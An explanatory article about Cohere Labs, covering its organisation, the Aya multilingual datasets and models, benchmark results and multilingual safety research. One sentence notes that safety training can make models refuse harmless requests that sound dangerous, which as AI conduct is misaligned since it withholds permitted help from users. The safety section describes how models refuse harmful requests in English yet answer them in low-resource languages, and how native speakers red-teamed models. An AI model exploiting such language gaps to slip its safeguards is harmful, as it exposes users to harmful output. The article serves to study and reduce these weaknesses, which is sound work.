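# Cohere Labs (formerly Cohere For AI): multilingual open models, safety across languages and the critique of Chatbot Arena

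## The lab: origins, organisation and leadership

Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. It opened in June 2022 as Cohere For AI and took its present name in April 2025. Its best-known work is Aya, a family of multilingual datasets and models that began as a volunteer project. The lab has also studied how well safety training works in languages other than English. In 2025, the paper "The Leaderboard Illusion" brought the lab to a wider public by arguing that Chatbot Arena, a much-watched public ranking of chatbots, favours a few large companies. Cohere's own models appear in that ranking, so it matters how independent the lab is from the company.

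A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. On its own, this training often produces a model that fails to answer questions, so developers add further stages. In instruction tuning, they train the model on pairs of requests and good answers. In preference training, a person or another model marks the better of two answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model to make answers like that one more likely. Both stages need examples in every language the model should handle. A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, even if it has many speakers. Hausa and Yoruba, for example, have tens of millions each.

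To compare two models, researchers often give both the same requests and have a human or model judge pick the better answer each time. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. A model that wins 55 out of 100, loses 35 and ties 10 has a win rate of 55%, but that figure means little unless readers know the opponent, the judge and the requests. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, even if the licence restricts what they can do with them. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and code, under a permissive licence. Companies often use "open source" for models that are only open-weight.

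### From for.ai to Cohere Labs

The lab grew out of for.ai, a research collaboration that a group of friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017, according to Cohere Labs' *Shaping the frontier of ML research*. It was meant to bring people starting careers in AI together with experienced researchers. Two of for.ai's founding members, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, co-founded Cohere in 2019, and in 2022 the company revived the idea with much more money.

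Cohere For AI announced its launch on 14 June 2022 as "a non-profit research lab and community" (Cohere For AI, 2022). It promised to do fundamental, open-source research in machine learning and to open the field to people who lacked a way in. Sara Hooker, who came from Google Brain, where she was a research scientist, led the lab. She had earlier founded Delta Analytics, a non-profit whose data scientists and engineers volunteer for other non-profits.

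Hooker wanted the lab to widen access to research. She told VentureBeat that people usually enter the field through a bachelor's degree, a master's and a doctorate, typically in parts of the world with few points of entry. She wanted a research community with a wider geographic spread, and said she would count it a success if one talented engineer from a place without access joined one of the lab's educational programs. Her own path was unusual. Fortune (2025) reported that she grew up moving between Mozambique, Eswatini, Kenya and Liberia, and attended a middle school in Mozambique that taught only in Portuguese.

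The launch announcement did not mention languages, which is a little surprising given what the lab became. Hooker told VentureBeat that the research would cover efficiency and the computing power that machine learning needs. In TechCrunch's *AI startup Cohere launches a nonprofit research lab* (2022), she added bias mitigation and called AI safety and the robust use of models a core part of the work. The lab's publications in its first six months did include work on compressing multilingual models, according to a summary of *Exploring the Unknown, Together*, Cohere's review of 2022.

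### Staff, volunteers, scholars and grants

Cohere calls the lab a "hybrid lab", according to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*. It has a paid research staff and a much larger network of volunteers, the Open Science Community. The staff jobs resemble those at other corporate labs that publish. Cohere (2026) advertised in July for a senior research scientist who cares about mentoring newcomers, and offered an independent research agenda and the freedom to publish openly.

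The community meets on the chat platform Discord and is open to applications from researchers, engineers, linguists, social scientists and what Cohere Labs' *Open Science Community* calls "lifelong learners". Under the rules in Cohere Labs' *This is where all the magic happens*, members propose activities, and a proposer who attracts enough interest becomes a "Community Lead" with support from the lab's staff. Some activities teach, while others help members find collaborators. Cohere Labs lists a monthly session in which three to five speakers pitch research ideas and then look for people to work with. In July 2025 members ran a free online summer school that drew over 2,000 registrations, and more than 1,300 of those registered attended live sessions, according to Cohere Labs' *From Showing Up to Leading*.

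At the end of 2022 the community had over 800 members in 90 countries. In March 2026 Cohere Labs reported 4,500 members from 150 countries. These are the lab's own counts of people who have joined, and they don't show how many do research.

To advertise its community, the lab has published the story of two members, which shows what membership can lead to but is not evidence of what usually happens. Jebish Purbey joined from Nepal, where he had few chances to work on machine learning research, and helped to build INCLUDE and Kaleidoscope, two multilingual test sets, becoming a co-author of the papers. Ram Kadiyala joined to find collaborators and captained a team in the 2024 round of Expedition Aya, a community research challenge, where they worked on detecting AI-generated text in several languages. The two got in touch after noticing each other's work and founded the ML Agents Group, which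 has since produced papers on cultural representation in models that handle images and text, on adding local knowledge to language models, and on testing models on data science. Cohere Labs reports that AACL 2025, an Asia-Pacific conference on language technology, accepted three of them. The paper that Kadiyala and Purbey consider their strongest from the early period, on text detection, did not yet have a publication venue. Within two years both were leading their own projects and bringing in others as leaders, and Kadiyala was preparing an open-source model for South Asian languages with computing time from the company Anyscale.

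Cohere also benefits from the arrangement. In a post of 4 December 2026, it described how Irem Ergun found the lab four years earlier, immediately joined the community and now works on reinforcement learning at the company.

The Research Scholars Program is more selective than the community and, unlike it, pays participants. It is an eight-month, full-time, remote-first apprenticeship; Cohere Labs' *Research Scholar* gives the dates of the latest round as 12 January to 29 August 2026. Applicants need no publications or project proposal, since the lab matches scholars to projects and mentors. Cohere Labs' *Scholars Program* lists three cohorts since 2023, with scholars from 18 countries and 14 published papers. Several of those papers are central to the lab's multilingual work, including the report on the Aya 23 models and a study of how to reduce harm in many languages at once. The program's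 future is unclear. Cohere's site menu still listed it in November 2026, but the menu on the post of 4 December has only the community and the grants under "Initiatives". Cohere does not seem to have explained the omission.

Catalyst Grants give academics, civic institutions and organisations with a social purpose free access to Cohere's API, through which programmers use its models. Two years after the launch, Cohere said grants had supported over 75 researchers in 18 countries. One recent grant went to Lemy, a Toronto non-profit tool that helps frontline workers find housing, food and employment services for people. The grants use the company's computing time, but they introduce its models to people who might otherwise have used a competitor's.

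### Is it a non-profit?

In June 2022 Hooker told TechCrunch that the lab was "structured as a nonprofit". It would rely on Cohere for resources and funding, but "a distinct separation" between the two would preserve its independence. TechCrunch expected some researchers to be sceptical anyway and pointed to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, then moved to a capped-profit structure and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Hooker accepted that the burden of proof lay with the lab.

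"Structured as a nonprofit" could mean that the lab is a separate legal entity, with its own directors and a duty to its stated purpose, which Cohere could not simply redirect. It could also mean that the lab is a department that Cohere does not expect to make money and that lasts as long as the company wants it to. The most direct support for a separate entity is the phrase "a registered non-profit" in Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Cohere*, a partner page at the University of Edinburgh. The page gives no registration number or country of registration, and Cohere probably supplied the wording, since the text switches to "our mission" and "we".

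The evidence that the lab is a department of Cohere is stronger, at least for recent years. In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), dated 30 January, Cohere Inc. refers to "our research lab, Cohere Labs" and treats the Scholars Program, the community and the grants as its own initiatives, for which it collects and uses applicants' data. (It also collects what grant holders enter into its models and what the models return, and may use both to improve its products after taking steps to de-identify them.) The July 2026 advertisement calls the lab "the dedicated research arm of Cohere" and offers its scientists the benefits of Cohere employees, so the company appears to pay the researchers directly as well as supply the grants. It is still unclear whether a separate entity ever existed and, if it did, what became of it.

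The lab no longer consistently calls itself a "non-profit". In April 2025, just after the renaming, *Exploring the unknown, together*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, described it as "Cohere's non-profit research lab". The 2026 version has the same sentence without "non-profit", but the Scholars Program page still used the word in June 2026. This looks more like uneven editing than a change of legal status on a particular day, but this is a guess, as neither Cohere nor the lab seems to have explained it publicly.

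The boundary has also blurred on the lab's Hugging Face account, which now carries company products such as the translation model North Small Translate and the coding model North Mini Code. The lab is best regarded as a corporate research department that publishes a lot of its work. This doesn't justify dismissing its findings, but those that compare Cohere's models with other companies', or that concern a ranking in which Cohere competes, need closer scrutiny.

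### New leadership

Hooker announced on 11 August 2025 that she would leave the following month. Three days later, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau* that Cohere had hired Pineau as its first chief AI officer. Pineau, a computer scientist in Montreal, had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research labs until May. At Cohere she was to lead research on the company's technology, advise on new products and oversee Cohere Labs. Making one executive responsible for both the lab and the research behind the products fits poorly with the separation Hooker had described three years earlier.

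Hooker stayed until the end of September to see the Scholars Program applications through. She then co-founded the company Adaption Labs, according to labindex, an anonymous directory of AI companies.

Marzieh Fadaee, a staff research scientist under Hooker, succeeded her. Fadaee has a doctorate from the University of Amsterdam and had led language research at the Dutch start-up Zeta Alpha before joining Cohere in early 2023. Fadaee (2025) announced her new role as head of the lab on 5 September. BetaKit asked Cohere what the lab's strategy would now be but had received no answer when it published. The change was part of a wider turnover in the company's leadership, in which Cohere also lost its president and replaced its chief technology officer. An undated Cohere Labs community conference page, online in March 2026, lists Fadaee as head and Pineau as chief AI officer, and there is no sign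 of a change since.

### What the lab works on now

The research has moved towards agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The July 2026 advertisement lists efficiency, optimization, reasoning, multimodality, agentic systems and human–AI collaboration as example fields, but not multilingual work.

Recent papers suggest that the lab has not dropped multilingual research. Cohere Labs' *Research Papers* list has five entries for October 2026. Three are labelled "multilingual", including AFRIGUARD, which is about safety and refusals in African languages. The other two are labelled "agents". One, dated 12 October, is about teams of coding agents as a way to use more computing power while a model works on a problem, rather than during training. The other, dated 8 October, is about the economics of automation. The list includes papers by Cohere's technical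 staff as well as by the lab, so a paper's inclusion doesn't prove that the lab did the work.

The economics paper belongs to a lab project, Future(s) of Work, which brings together people from machine learning, economics, design and ethics to study how AI changes jobs. Its dataset, the Agentic Task Ecosystem, draws on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Cohere analysed more than 694,000 tools from 123,000 public MCP servers and matched them to the tasks that make up occupations. If a tool exists for part of a bookkeeper's job, a developer thought it worth building, but employers may not use it and it may not work well. Even so, this is firmer evidence than guesses by people or models about which tasks AI could do.

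On 16 September 2026 Cohere, the lab's parent company, announced a definitive agreement to combine with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval. Some of the multilingual research now takes place through Cohere's own partnerships. In May, the Montreal AI institute Mila (2026) announced one such partnership to study how to evaluate models across languages and cultures, beginning with Quebec French.

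### The argument over compute thresholds

The lab has also taken part in debates on regulation, most visibly with Hooker's essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). A compute threshold is a rule that places extra duties on developers of any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used 10^26; the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Hooker argued that such rules, as governments had written them, were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, instruction tuning and preference training let small models outperform much larger ones, and a model can also gain ability from computing done after training, which a count of training operations misses. If governments keep thresholds at all, she wanted them to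 adjust the thresholds as the field changes and use other measures of risk as well. The case for thresholds is mostly practical. Developers can estimate training compute before they train a model, and because compute tracks cost, thresholds spare small developers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. This filter will miss risky models if better methods let developers train them with less compute than the threshold, and lowering the threshold to catch them would also catch many weaker models.

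## How the Aya datasets and models were built

Hooker's essay on compute thresholds relied on the observation that better data and further training can make a small model outperform a much larger one. The Aya models use the same methods because most languages lack data. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) cited a survey in which 73% of popular instruction-tuning datasets were mainly English. A model trained on those datasets may follow instructions badly in Turkish even if it was also trained on plenty of Turkish text.

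All the languages in a model share the same parameters, so adding more leaves each with less of the model's capacity, and training on one can interfere with what the model has learned from another. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. It makes wide coverage especially hard for small models, as Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tiny Aya*. Training on one language can also improve a model's performance in another, but mostly when the two are related. For example, training on Hindi will probably help with Marathi but not much with Finnish.

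### The Aya Dataset

The lab began by asking people to write examples in their own languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project, run with the lab's Open Science Community, in which 2,997 people from 119 countries registered on a purpose-built website. They were unpaid and didn't need to know anything about AI.

Volunteers could write a new prompt and answer from scratch, ideally about their own culture, history or literature. They could also edit an existing pair, or give one a thumbs up or down. The website passed new pairs to other speakers of the language for editing, then passed the edits to further reviewers for rating. Singh and colleagues kept an edit only if it changed at least five characters, and left out languages with fewer than 50 contributions. This left 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. Volunteers wrote 138,844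 of the pairs from scratch and produced the other 65,270 by editing.

Some contributors misunderstood the format. One, who made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic, used part of a text as the prompt and the rest as the answer, with no instruction. Halfway through, the organisers introduced the Aya Score, an average of other contributors' ratings of a person's examples, and displayed it on a public leaderboard. Answers then became longer, as the guidelines encouraged people to expand short answers into full sentences. Length is only a rough guide to quality, since its correlation with reviewers' approval was 0.27.

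Reviewers approved about 81% of the volunteers' original pairs, compared with about 50% of those from xP3, an older multilingual collection. This suggests the new data is good, but the reviewers were volunteers on the same project.

Contributions were very uneven across languages. Malagasy has 14,597 examples, while Kurdish has 79. The median language had 15 contributors, but one person supplied all the Zulu examples and another all the Sindhi ones. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples. A model trained on such data may learn one person's style and interests as if they were typical of the language. Even data from many contributors can cover a narrow range of subjects. Singh and colleagues give the example of French data that covers the food and history of France but little from Québec, Togo or Senegal. Burmese started with 35 keen volunteers, who withdrew when civil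 war broke out, so some of the gaps weren't due to a lack of motivation.

### Templates and machine translation

Volunteers wrote about 204,000 examples, which is not much for training a model in dozens of languages. The lab therefore built the much larger Aya Collection using two methods that took less human work.

The first method was templating, which turns an existing dataset into requests and answers. For example, a template can put "Is this review favourable?" before each film review in a dataset labelled positive or negative, and use the label as the answer. Fluent speakers wrote templates for 44 datasets, usually in the language of the data, whereas earlier collections had mostly used English instructions or translations of them. The second method was machine translation. Singh and colleagues translated 19 datasets into 101 languages with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta.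 They dropped two outputs, Arabic in Latin script and Minangkabau in Arabic script, after finding serious errors.

The Aya Collection has 513 million examples in 114 languages, about 2,500 times as many as volunteers wrote or edited. The Aya Dataset and the Aya Collection both have an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

### Aya 101

Üstün and colleagues used this data to train Aya 101, a model released in February 2024 that follows instructions in 101 languages. They started from mT5, a Google model with 13 billion parameters. It was weaker than newer models, but they chose it because it was pretrained on 101 languages, and it is hard to train a model to follow instructions in a language missing from its pretraining data. They left out the volunteers' Wolof examples because mT5 was not pretrained on Wolof.

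The training run used 25 million examples, and the volunteers' pairs would have made up less than 1% of them without extra weight. The researchers tested three mixtures with different shares of human-written, templated and translated data. In the one that favoured human writing, the volunteers' pairs filled a quarter of the run, so each appeared about 31 times. In another, translated data filled 70%. For some of the translated data, Cohere's commercial model Command generated answers to about 62,000 English prompts, and the translation model NLLB translated the results into 93 languages. Cohere's terms forbid training other models on Command's output, but the company made an exception for the lab.

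In human evaluations covering seven languages, Aya 101 had a 75% win rate against mT0x, a model the lab had made by training mT5 on an extended version of xP3. Paid professional annotators judged responses to 200 general prompts, which were either English originals or machine translations corrected by people. Because both models were built on mT5, the comparison was a good way to find out whether the new data helped, but it didn't test Aya 101 against the best chatbots of the time.

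### Aya 23 and Aya Expanse

The next model, Aya 23, covers only 23 languages. It was released in May 2024 in versions with 8 and 35 billion parameters. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), whose experiments used the smaller version, the team had realised that adding so many languages was hurting performance. In *Aya 23*, Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues (2024) reported that the new model beat Aya 101 in the languages the new model covers, by up to 41.6% on a translated test of general knowledge. However, Aya 23 also started from a newer Cohere model instead of mT5, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from dropping languages.

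Aya Expanse followed in October 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Cohere's *Aya Family of Models* also lists 23 languages for these models. In *Aya Expanse*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) attributed the models' improvement largely to three techniques.

The first, data arbitrage, is a way to produce synthetic training examples. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model write answers and train a smaller model on them. But a teacher that writes good French may write poor Turkish, and the smaller model will copy its mistakes. In data arbitrage, several teachers answer each prompt, and a reward model (one trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores the answers. The developers keep the highest-scoring answer, so the chosen teacher can differ from one prompt to the next, even within a language. If the reward model scores Turkish answers inaccurately,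 the developers will keep the wrong ones.

The second technique is preference training in all 23 languages, where most earlier work had used only English or a few others. The answers left over from data arbitrage are useful here, since the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt make a ready pair. The lab used a method called direct preference optimization. For a prompt *x* with a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻, training minimises

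−log σ( β [ log π(*y*⁺|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π(*y*⁻|*x*)/π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage of training, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The constant β controls how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. After a first stage on the existing pairs, the lab had the model write several new answers to each prompt, scored them with the reward model and trained on the new pairs. It did this three times.

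The third technique, model merging, combines separately trained models by arithmetic on their parameters. In the simplest version, the merged model's parameters are θ = *a*θ₁ + (1 − *a*)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two models and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. This works only if the models have the same architecture, and usually only if they started from the same trained model, because otherwise the same parameter can play a different role in each. For Aya Expanse, the lab trained models on different groups of languages and then averaged their parameters. Each model could specialise without competition from all the other languages, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

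Dang, Singh and colleagues tested Aya Expanse on difficult prompts translated into its 23 languages, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The larger version had a 54.0% win rate against Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has more than twice as many parameters. The highest win rate against any rival was 76.6%. The techniques have stayed more relevant than the rankings because those rivals are long out of date.

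### Aya Vision

Aya Vision (2025) added image input, so users can ask about a photograph or chart in any of 23 languages. Training a language model on images tends to damage its ability with text. To limit this, the lab merged the image-trained model with the text model it had started from. Merging also improved answers about images. Chang's *Tiny Aya Vision*, which describes a community project to add images to the lab's smallest model, reports that merging raised the 8-billion-parameter Aya Vision's win rate against a rival model, Pangea-7B, from 58.1% to 70.0%.

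*Equally Fluent in Many Languages* compares the models with others, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. On AyaVisionBench, the lab's own test, the 8-billion-parameter version won up to 79% of comparisons with six models of similar size, and 63% with Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which is more than ten times larger. The 32-billion-parameter version won 50% to 64% of comparisons with models more than twice its size. These figures were impressive for the time, but would be more convincing if someone else had designed the test.

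### Tiny Aya

With Tiny Aya, the lab returned to broad language coverage, this time in a smaller model. It supports 70 languages and has 3.35 billion parameters, about a quarter of Aya 101's. Salamanca and colleagues tried at several stages to limit the drawbacks of supporting so many languages.

The lab started with the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. A tokenizer built mainly from English text splits Khmer or Amharic into many small pieces, which makes the model slower in those languages. To avoid this, the lab chose how much text to use from each language by multiplying two weights, one for the available data and one for the group of languages that share its family and script. The resulting tokenizer split Khmer, Telugu, Gujarati and the Ge'ez script of Amharic into fewer pieces than rival tokenizers did.

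The instruction data came largely from translation and from other models. For each language, the lab used whichever of two translation models scored better. It then rewrote some prompts to make them more natural, harder or more relevant to local culture. For some datasets, three teacher models (Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's Command A) each answered a prompt, and Command A combined the best parts into a new answer. This extends data arbitrage, since the new answer can take its facts from one teacher and its phrasing from another.

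Tiny Aya Global is the general version, and there are also three regional versions. Cohere's *Tiny Aya* recommends Earth for African and West Asian languages, Fire for South Asian ones, and Water for European and Asia-Pacific ones. To make each regional version, the lab trained a model on that group's data and merged it with the global model, because regional training alone weakened safety and general instruction-following. It tried several merging methods and proportions and chose by average performance across the region, while also considering performance in the weakest language. The regional versions help most with translation from English. On ChrF, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation's character sequences match those of a human translation, the gain over the global model averaged 5.5 points for South Asian languages and 1.7 for African ones.

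The model is small enough for a phone only after compression. At the usual two bytes per parameter it would take up about 6.7 GB, and in the lab's tests it ran out of memory even on recent phones. Storing most parameters in about four bits each reduces its size to 2.14 GB and lowers the quality of open-ended answers by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. The compressed model writes about 32 tokens (word pieces) a second on an iPhone 17 Pro and about 10 on an iPhone 13. Someone with a poor internet connection could use it offline.

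The lab has since adapted the model for reasoning. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), researchers raised the amount of text it can handle from about 8,000 to 32,000 tokens to study reasoning in many languages. One version, described in Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*, reasons in English before it answers, and a sister model reasons in the language of the prompt.

### Tiny Aya against other small models

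Salamanca and colleagues compared Tiny Aya Global with open-weight models of similar size, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which came out a few weeks after Tiny Aya. They stopped using win rates, the main measure for earlier Aya models, because during development Tiny Aya had a win rate above 90% against Gemma3-4B in Welsh just by answering in Welsh, however badly. Instead, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each answer for accuracy, fluency, coherence and how well it followed the instructions. The Welsh result also casts some doubt on the win rates reported for earlier Aya models.

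The table shows average scores, with the standard deviation across languages in brackets. A low standard deviation means the model performs similarly in all the languages.

| Model | Translation (Flores, 66 languages) | Open-ended answers (mDolly, 66) | Mathematics (GlobalMGSM, 35) | Knowledge (Global MMLU, 42) | Difficult prompts (mArenaHard, 66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 43.5 (14.0) | 86.9 (6.2) | 52.8 (11.7) | 44.9 (7.3) | 67.4 (6.1) |
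| Gemma3-4B | 38.9 (20.0) | 77.6 (24.9) | 55.4 (26.5) | 45.3 (6.6) | 65.8 (23.2) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.1 (19.4) | 81.1 (18.3) | 62.5 (26.7) | 54.8 (10.3) | 76.7 (15.5) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 32.0 (18.7) | 61.6 (29.7) | 49.6 (34.0) | 46.8 (10.7) | 63.7 (24.4) |

Tiny Aya is the best of these models at translation and everyday requests, and by far the most consistent across languages on open-ended answers and mathematics. On average, Qwen3.5-4B is clearly better at difficult prompts, mathematics and factual knowledge. In African languages, however, Tiny Aya solved 39.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with 20.9% for Qwen3.5-4B. Qwen is probably the better choice for a general assistant in a widely spoken language, and Tiny Aya for translation into Hausa or Zulu.

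The comparison favours Tiny Aya in that the 66 languages in three of the columns are ones the lab chose to support, and some rivals support far fewer (Ministral about a dozen). *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), which compares models of up to 9 billion parameters, reports much less favourable results. Tiny Aya was strongly skewed towards the languages with the most data and underperformed in low- and mid-resource ones. That test includes languages outside Tiny Aya's 70, such as Abkhaz, Bhojpuri and Belarusian, which may explain part of the disagreement. If so, Tiny Aya performs evenly across the languages it supports but poorly in others.

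### 101, 23 or 70 languages?

The lab's changes of direction are weak evidence that the curse of multilinguality held back its earlier models or that it later overcame the problem, because each new model also had a different base, different data and different training methods. To measure how adding languages affects performance, the lab would have to train two otherwise identical models, one on 23 languages and one on 70.

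The results suggest that Tiny Aya's broad language coverage weakens it in some areas. It trails on knowledge, which takes up capacity, and its translations are worse than Gemma3-4B's in some high-resource European languages. It does best in languages that competing models cover poorly. It seems to divide a small model's limited capacity differently, and I expect the curse of multilinguality to affect it as much as any other model of its size. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the user. It helps a Yoruba speaker a lot and slightly hurts a German speaker, who has plenty of other models to choose from.

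### How open are the models?

Cohere Labs calls Aya 101 "open source" on the project's web page, *Aya*. That is fair, as the weights and instruction data are public and the Apache licence allows commercial use. Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Aya Vision and Tiny Aya come under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for tiny-aya-base* also requires users to follow the lab's acceptable use policy and tick a box promising non-commercial use.

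Even a more generous licence would not make Tiny Aya fully open-source, because some of its original training data is proprietary. The lab's model cards accurately describe it as "open weights". A more serious objection is that volunteers gave their work to a dataset that anyone may use commercially, and the lab used it to train models that a start-up in Lagos or Kathmandu may not build a business on. In Cohere's defence, researchers can study and adapt the models for free, and the company would otherwise be giving competitors something it sells. The start-up can also train another model on the Aya Dataset if it has the money and skill.

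### Translated data and model judges

Machine translation makes mistakes, and even correct translations tend to be stilted and keep the assumptions of the English original. Singh and colleagues give the example of a question that asks whether "bleak" or "weary" is a species of fish. NLLB translated the options into Spanish words meaning "discouraged" and "tired", which left no right answer.

The lab defends its use of translated data by saying that many languages would otherwise have almost no data. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) provides some support for this. It trained Tiny Aya Global further on instructions in 36 European languages, comparing direct translations with versions adapted to each language. In Norwegian Nynorsk, which Tiny Aya does not officially support, a measure of word overlap with reference answers rose from 0.162 to 0.238 with direct translation and to 0.245 with adaptation. Almost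 all of the gain came from having any Nynorsk data. However, this is only one language, and word overlap misses much of what makes a text sound natural.

Translated tests provide weaker evidence. The lab translated the mDolly and mArenaHard prompts with the same systems it had used for Tiny Aya's training data, so training on their style may have given the model an advantage. Model judges also have biases and may be least reliable in the languages where Tiny Aya's reported gains are largest. Salamanca and colleagues acknowledge that judges are imperfect and that translation adds noise, and they treat the scores as a rough guide. The mathematics result in African languages is the best evidence that the gains are real, because native speakers had checked those translations and each answer is either right or wrong.

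## Safety and cultural bias across languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using examples that are mostly in English. A model may then refuse a request in English but answer the same request in Yoruba, and a developer who tests only in English won't notice. Safety training is meant to protect ordinary users as well as stop attackers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when users weren't trying to get round the model's safeguards.

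Part of the reason may be how models represent requests internally. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal that accompanies refusal in English. For harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, less than 10% of that signal remained in most model-language pairs. The models seemed to represent what a request was about without connecting it to refusal.

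Translating English safety examples may help, but it does not address harms that English datasets don't contain, such as a local slur or an old ethnic grievance. A translated test will miss them too. The lab argued for culturally specific safety work in a 2024 primer for policymakers, *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues). Weak safeguards in other languages matter to English speakers too, since anyone can write to a model in any language. In a 2026 brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats these weaknesses as a route to severe misuse.

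### Global and local harms

The lab's most thorough attempt to reduce the problem began with red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write roughly 900 harmful prompts in each language. The speakers labelled a prompt "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, and "local" if recognising it took knowledge of a particular culture or its history. A question about how to kill oneself is global. One local prompt asks in Filipino why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The harm is easy to miss without knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out.

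Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% were labeled local. The share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino, which may reflect differences in how each group of writers understood the label as much as differences between cultures.

To make training data, the researchers took 100 of these prompts per language, half global and half local, and had Cohere's Command R+ write variations. Command R+ and Aya 23 each answered the new prompts, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. In the main experiment, these examples made up 15% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary requests. The starting model was an early version of the smaller Aya 23, which had no particular safety training.

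The study compared four methods: fine-tuning on the preferred answers, fine-tuning on answers chosen at random from each pair, preference training on the starting model, and preference training after fine-tuning on the preferred answers. The tests left out Serbian and Filipino, which Aya 23 does not support, and covered the other six languages.

Fine-tuning on preferred answers cut harmful output by 56.6%, and fine-tuning followed by preference training cut it by 54.7%. Both models also gave better answers to ordinary requests. The fine-tuned model had a 67.4% win rate against the starting model, and the model with both stages had 71%. Preference training alone reduced harmful output less and had a win rate of only 48%. Safety training left all three models worse at translation than the starting model.

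The gains varied a lot by language. On prompts that native speakers wrote, harmful output fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but by only 32.1% in French, where local harm increased. The researchers couldn't explain this. Overall, the model with both stages of training produced 64.2% less global harm and 59.7% less local harm.

Surprisingly, a model trained only on local examples reduced global harm by 77.8%, compared with 66.2% for one trained only on global examples. If this holds up, culturally specific data is useful well beyond the culture it comes from. But training on both kinds reduced global harm by 64.3%, less than either kind alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they reinforce each other. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on these results.

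GPT-4 judged which answers were harmful, and it flagged fewer than people did. Paid native speakers who rated a sample found harm in 56.7% of the starting model's answers, compared with GPT-4's 30.8%. For the model with both stages of training, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. The human ratings therefore also show an improvement, with the share of harmful answers falling by 46%. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and people as high, but it was 66.8% on the starting model's answers, and two raters labelling at random at those rates would agree about 47% of the time.

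It is also unclear whether the method works in low-resource languages, where *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported little to no improvement from safety training. That finding is compatible with the lab's results, because the lab worked with six widely written languages that its model already handled well.

### Merging safety with usefulness

In a follow-up, *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether merging models could balance safety and usefulness better than mixing the training data. They trained one model on safety examples and another on general ones, merged the two, and compared the result with a model trained on the 15% mixture. The table shows the results after preference training, averaged over the same six languages.

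| Model | Fall in harmful output | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 15% safety data | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Merged by simple averaging | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| Merged by TIES | 65.1% | 63.6% |

The researchers favour SLERP, which blends two models' parameters along an arc instead of a straight line. It beat the mixture on both measures. The model trained only on safety data did too, and it reduced harm by ten percentage points more than SLERP, with a win rate three points lower. These results show little of the tradeoff between safety and general performance that merging was supposed to ease. One reason may be that the general test consists of 200 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to reveal whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, a common side effect of safety training.

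The benefit also depended on the stage of training. When the researchers merged models that had only been fine-tuned, three of the four merging methods led to more harmful output than training on the mixture did. But merging models trained separately in each language produced up to 6.6% less harmful output than training one model on all the languages together, and general quality was up to 3.8% higher.

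### How little safety research looks beyond English

These studies are unusual in their field. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. English dominated, and its lead was growing. Even other languages with plenty of digital text received very little attention, and researchers usually studied them only as part of a large multilingual set. Papers about English often didn't name the language they covered.

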